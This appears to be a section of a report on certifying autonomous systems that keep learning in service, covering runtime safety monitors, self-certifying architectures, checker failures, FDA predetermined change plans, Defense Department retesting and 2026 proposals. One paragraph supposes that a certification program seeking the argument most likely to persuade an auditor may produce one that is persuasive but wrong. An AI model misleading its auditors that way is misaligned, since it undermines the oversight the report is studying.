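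Schneider and Trapp show how to specify the certificates, turn them into models that a computer can evaluate during operation, and use those models to judge safety. Schneider's *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems* applies the method to an industrial case study of vehicles driving in a platoon. Fraunhofer IESE also describes a factory version, in which software combines the certificates of separate machines and checks that they fit together whenever somebody regroups the machines. These applications are good evidence that engineers can write such certificates for realistic machines, but much weaker evidence about learning, because what changes is mostly which machines work together, while each machine's own behaviour stays as certified.

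If a lorry learned to brake more gently, its 10-metre guarantee could become false while its certificate stayed the same. The developer could verify the guarantee for everything the lorry is allowed to learn, but that would require the limits on learning discussed earlier. Alternatively, the certificate could require something the lorry can measure, such as a minimum braking force in its last ten stops, but this would detect gentler braking only after it had happened.

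### Systems that monitor their own approval

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that a system assesses whether it is still within the bounds under which people certified it. They do not expect the system to recertify itself once it has left those bounds.

The design gives the agent a self model, which describes what each of its parts should do, and a safety model, which holds the limits and assumptions from the original safety case. If the self model lists a sensor as reporting 20 times a second and it now reports 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and rely on another. Two other models describe the agent's tasks and its interactions with people.

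Fisher and colleagues illustrate the design with a drone that must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second. The self model states that

$$\text{antenna works} \iff (\text{drone can send} \wedge \text{drone can receive}).$$

When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the drone cannot send and reports a safety violation. This inference is invalid because the formula implies only that a drone with a broken antenna cannot both send and receive, so it may still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues allow for this at the next step, where the agent may find that only receiving has failed and that the requirement can still be met. An agent that acted on the monitor's first report might make an unnecessary emergency landing.

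The paper presents a framework but does not test it on a real or simulated drone. Fisher and colleagues plan to write the first monitors by hand, since extracting them automatically from a long safety case in ordinary English would be very difficult. For a Soar agent, somebody would also have to keep the self model up to date, because a model that omitted recently learned chunks would no longer describe the agent accurately.

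Mazo, Madeira and colleagues (2019), in *A Self-certifiable Architecture for Critical Systems Powered by Probabilistic Logic Artificial Intelligence*, propose automating more of the paperwork. Their design has four solvers that run on the same rule engine. The first checks whether the system still meets its critical requirements in its current environment. If it doesn't, the second looks for a new configuration that does. The third checks whether the developers followed the process prescribed by the industry's standard. The fourth combines these results into an argument for the auditor, which another program turns into ordinary language. If the auditor objects, the fourth solver can try to answer the objection.

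Earlier work used the same kind of engine to build legal arguments that a judge would likely accept, and Mazo and colleagues see certification as a similar task. The comparison is a little worrying because a program that looks for the argument most likely to persuade an auditor may find one that is persuasive but wrong. The auditor would therefore need to check the evidence separately.

Using the same engine for the vehicle's high-level reasoning and for checking that reasoning would be efficient, but a fault in the engine could produce a bad decision and then approve it. Mazo and colleagues planned trials in railway security, medical imaging and manufacturing. They acknowledge that the existing engine is impractical for real-time use, and that it can learn the probabilities in its rules but not new rules.

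### Trusting the checker

All these schemes replace some trust in the agent with trust in a checker, its model and its acceptance criteria. This is worthwhile if the checker is simpler than the agent and doesn't change while the agent learns, but the schemes can still fail in several ways.

The criteria for checking learned behaviour may be wrong in the circumstances where they matter most. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their flight displays went blank. The display system had detected a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. Whoever chose that limit was presumably thinking of normal flight, and the designers of a checker for learned behaviour could easily make the same kind of assumption.

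Other assumptions are impossible to monitor. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched about because its autopilot was following essentially random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure was designed on the assumption that there would be at most one. Rushby points out that the unit could not simply have checked this assumption, because it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty.

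One response is to monitor the system for behaviour it never showed in testing. Rushby suggests this for conventional software, where such behaviour may reveal a hidden fault. It works poorly for a learning agent, because almost everything useful it learns will be new. The monitor would either raise constant alarms or have to learn as well.

In slides with the title *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) estimates how good a monitor must be if it switches an aircraft into an adaptive mode for emergencies. Let $f$ be the proportion of flights that need the adaptive mode, $c_1$ the cost of not switching when it is needed, and $c_2$ the cost of switching when it is not. Rushby's bound on the risk includes the term

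$$(1-f)\,c_2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that could make it switch unnecessarily. The most that the adaptive mode can save is $f c_1$. So the bound can show that the mode is worth having only if

$$P < \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

If one flight in a million needs the mode and the two mistakes are equally harmful, $P$ must be below about one in a million. Rushby thinks a monitor generated by formal methods might plausibly be perfect with respect to its specification. He thinks the likelier weakness is a flawed safety case, which would make the monitor correctly check the wrong property, a problem that better checking software would not fix.

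Repeated checking also gives errors more chances to get through. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles proposes ten changes each per day, one proposal in 20 is unsafe, and the checker misses one unsafe proposal in 100. The fleet would then accept

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{100} = 5$$

unsafe changes a day. A checker that finds 99% of unsafe changes sounds impressive, and would be very useful to an engineer who reviewed its decisions before releasing a new version each year. It is nowhere near good enough to approve changes alone, unless a separate monitor and back-up controller limit the harm.

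### Changes approved in advance

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on systems that do not learn in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has gone further by letting manufacturers agree future changes with it in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept these agreements, called predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer does not need to submit a new application for a later change that follows the plan.

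The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

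Suppose a program looks for signs of cancer in lung scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer could release a version that passed, but it would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the program to look for heart disease as well.

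The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. The manufacturer has to say which kind it intends, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. So American rules do not exclude a medical device that learns in service, but its manufacturer must specify the changes closely enough for the FDA to judge them in advance, and explain how each will be tested. This is much easier for a new version prepared in a laboratory than for a device that alters itself while in use.

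A similar plan for the air taxi could cover an agent that learns to rank six approved landing sites, because engineers can list the possible rankings and test them. A plan stating only that the agent will write new rules as it needs them would hardly describe a specific change. An aircraft has less time to recover from a bad update than a program whose results a doctor reviews, so an aviation authority would have reason to ask for stronger tests.

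### Retesting military systems

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. They include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken anything. The department prefers these to be automated where feasible.

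Taken literally, this rules out uninterrupted learning in any system it covers. An agent that adjusted its preferences after every mission would need retesting each time. In practice, a developer would probably retrain the system at intervals and test each new version before use, as the FAA expects for frozen systems.

Regression tests are particularly weak at checking learned rules because they repeat situations that engineers have already thought of. The chunk described earlier, which ignores the wind, would pass every old test run in calm weather. Testers would need to look at what the agent had learned and write new tests for it, which is far easier with a few chunks than with a neural network.

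### Proposals made in 2026

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes extending aviation's existing certification process into service. Operators would watch for drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives or the results it produces, and any retraining would be overseen. The paper draws on interviews with experts and a review of standards and earlier research. It finds that guidance for the period after approval is still vague and often leaves the work to developers and operators. Its framework is conceptual, so it shows where the new checks would fit but not how much drift an aircraft can tolerate.

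In *CRAB-H*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose certifying healthcare robots for one task at a time. A robot might qualify to deliver meals but not to help a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. To qualify for helping the patient, it would have to detect them tilting more than 8 degrees from the planned movement and begin to support them within 150 milliseconds. A robot must pass every critical requirement separately, so excellent navigation cannot make up for poor fall detection. If independent evaluators cannot agree closely enough on how to score an ability, the robot gets no credit for it, and the operator must use precautions such as human supervision.

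Certifying a robot separately for each task could reduce the retesting needed after a change. A robot that had learned a better route to the kitchen, for example, might need retesting only for meal delivery. This works if the tasks use separate knowledge, but in Soar they share the same memories, so a chunk learned while carrying trays could fire while the robot was lifting a patient. The developer would have to show that this could not happen before limiting the retesting to meal delivery.

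Eide and Holt have not yet evaluated a robot. They ask for only 15 or more simulated losses of balance, with none missed. A robot that misses 18% of such losses would still have a 5% chance of passing 15 trials. They describe their numbers as a starting point and want operators to keep collecting evidence after deployment. But if the robot keeps learning, operators cannot simply add the later trials to the earlier ones.
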